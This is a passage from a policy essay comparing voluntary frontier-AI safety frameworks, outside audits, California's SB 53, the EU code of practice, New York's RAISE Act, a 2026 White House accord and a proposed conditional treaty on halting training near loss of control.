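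Both companies planned outside audits, though nobody outside either company could require one. OpenAI wanted qualified third parties to repeat its tests or review its methods as often as its advisory group, leaders or board requested. Its worked examples added the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". Anthropic planned audits only for ASL-4, which it had not yet defined.

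Boards have not kept the policies stable either. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them from the last five months. Each version is public and dated, so outsiders can follow the changes, which satisfies part of METR's request about opaque revisions. But outsiders who learn of a change only when it is final can do little except complain.

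### Twelve of twenty

In 2024, Karnofsky sketched a timetable for moving beyond this arrangement. Voluntary adoption would grow for one to two years, during which AI safety institutes might advise on where the tripwires should be. Standards and outside audits would come next, followed by regulation, starting around September 2026 at the earliest.

Voluntary adoption grew quickly at first. When sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, METR counted three of them with detailed policies. The others were due to publish frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Three days before the summit opened, MLex (2025) reported that the British government had added several signatories, including Chinese companies. OpenAI (2025) published a report on its own progress the same day.

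METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the frameworks, included those of 11 of the 20 signatories in March 2025. By December METR had added only NVIDIA's, making 12. These came from ten of the original 16 signatories and two of the four that joined later.

METR named six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight signatories broke their promise, which matches METR's count if IBM and Samsung are included. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, but also Mistral, the leading AI company in France, which hosted the summit.

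A published framework is weak evidence that a company will do what it promised. The vague wording that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a study of earlier voluntary pledges found that companies did best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting model weights. This is a bad sign for if-then commitments that require secure weights.

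In slides for a talk, Bengio listed further weaknesses of responsible scaling policies: some companies had not adopted one, regulators did not enforce them, and they lacked numerical thresholds. He also expected companies to feel pressure to evade a pause or hide their progress. An outsider would need access to a company's records to discover either.

### Outside tests and audits

Outsiders have tested many models, but testing a model is different from auditing whether a company keeps its promises. Some people mistook early tests of GPT-4 and Claude by ARC Evals (now METR) for audits. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that the tests were informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, and that METR did not regard them as meaningful oversight.

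The British and American AI safety institutes ran joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, take these as proof that public bodies can test models from outside. They would have public bodies run the tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Accredited private firms could check a company's security and management, as they do in other high-risk industries. Those checks could start soon, because they use established methods and don't depend on settling what a capability test proves.

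An audit of an if-then commitment would need both model testing and access to the company's records. Suppose a company promises to delay a model if more than 10 per cent of novices succeed in a laboratory trial, and reports 8 per cent. A model tester could repeat the trial, but only someone with access to the company's records could discover that it had run three trials and reported the lowest result.

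Some outsiders have gained better access since 2023. Anthropic's February 2026 policy sets rules for external review of its risk reports, including how to choose reviewers and what they can see. METR's November 2026 conclusion about the speed of Anthropic's research drew on internal data. But Anthropic still wrote the rules for the review. Most public evidence from outsiders still concerns what models can do, and much less concerns whether a company followed its own policy.

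Karnofsky thought if-then commitments would probably need a supply of qualified auditors to succeed in the long run. His timetable had audits and standards well under way before governments made rules, but the rules came first.

### What the laws enforce

A law on if-then commitments can require a company to publish a framework and follow it, make particular promises enforceable, or set the condition itself. California chose the first, which also made some promises enforceable.

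California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and decide whether to release a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

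SB 53 contains no list of tripwires and does not require companies to promise a delay. If a company writes "we will not release a model that takes novices' success rate above 10 per cent" in its framework, the attorney general can enforce that. A rival that promises to "consider appropriate measures" has made a promise that is almost impossible to break. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer commitments, although the duty to describe their thresholds limits how vague they can be.

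Companies can also leave a strong promise out of the document the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A developer may also revise the framework the law covers, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law is unlikely to be the main reason, since staff were already discussing the change in January 2025.

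The fine is small for a large company, since one with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The law's other provisions may have more effect. It protects employees who report serious dangers, requires companies to report critical safety incidents, and bars materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knows about the two unreported trials would have somewhere to report them.

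The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring a delay. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models and covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory defines its own levels of risk for each, and may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The company therefore still sets much of the condition that would trigger a delay.

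The code calls for independent outside evaluators but allows exceptions, including when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI made much the same reservation in 2023. But under the AI Act the European Commission can demand information, and from August 2026 it can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million.

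The code also reaches some companies that the Seoul promise did not. Mistral signed it despite having no framework on METR's list, while Meta refused, although it had published a framework. METR (2025) drew mainly on the code's safety chapter to write an example framework that any developer can copy and fill in with their own details.

Legislatures in California and New York have passed bills that themselves set a condition for releasing a model. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The final version dropped the ban and follows the approach California adopted after the veto. It requires developers to report safety incidents within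 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027.

The trigger "unreasonable risk" would have been written by someone other than the developer, but it was vague. A court might have had to decide, probably after release, whether the model that raised novices' success from 4 to 9 per cent was unreasonably dangerous. A law could instead name a capability and a test, as Karnofsky did, but in 2024 he thought it was too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments. He suggested that they encourage companies to write their own in the meantime. The California and New York laws are closer to this interim advice than to the regulation at the end of his timetable.

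The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If the companies carry it out, they will supply some of the checking that was missing in 2023. An auditor could find that a company had broken its own commitment, but the company would decide what to do about it.

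| Text | Who writes the condition | What it adds to a company's promise | Who can penalise a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2025 | The company, for four dangers that the code names | No development, sale or use unless the company finds the risk acceptable | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | The company | A duty to publish a framework, follow it and explain changes | The state attorney general |
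| New York's RAISE Act, final version | The company | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The state attorney general |
| White House accord, 2026 | The company, if it has one | An outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody |

### A conditional treaty

None of these rules binds a developer in a country that has not adopted them. In November 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would apply if-then commitments to states. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes would set that threshold.

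A developer could continue if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent, or one in 50,000. This figure comes from nuclear safety, and nobody can measure the risk from AI that precisely. By a common statistical rule, supporting the figure from experience alone would take about 150,000 years of operation without an incident, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer's arguments.

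One reader objected that the proposal was presented as a solution but left the crucial part to the institutes. Delegation is not a flaw in itself, because legislatures often leave technical limits to expert agencies. The institutes are also independent of the companies, unlike the people who decide whether a company has met its own condition. But the objection is still a strong one, because an agency needs a method, and Britain's institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

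Scholefield and colleagues proposed some of the details in March 2025. States would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The institutes would set and revise this threshold, and test the models during development. Earlier treaty proposals put the first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and the paper does not choose a number. The threshold only determines which models the institutes examine.

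The wording of the final trigger is ambiguous. The paper requires developers to convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires states to pause development if the institutes determine that the model does. An institute might be unconvinced either way, as Anthropic and OpenAI were when they added safeguards in 2025. The first requirement would then stop the model, while the second would let training continue. A rule that doubt is enough for a pause could settle this, but it would make the treaty much harder to sign.

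The institutes would also have to trust one another. Each might be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models built in its own country, so the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's findings on Chinese models, and China would have to accept an American institute's findings on American ones. Governments can also change an institute's purpose. In 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on helping American companies compete.

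Scholefield and colleagues suggest catching cheating by tracking sales of AI chips, looking for data centres by satellite, and inspecting sites at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. They consider customs and financial records the most practical source, and monitoring devices inside the chips the least practical. Most of these methods would show where the computing power is and roughly how much of it someone is using. A state could use them to check whether a rival had crossed the computing threshold, but not to find out what the resulting model can do.
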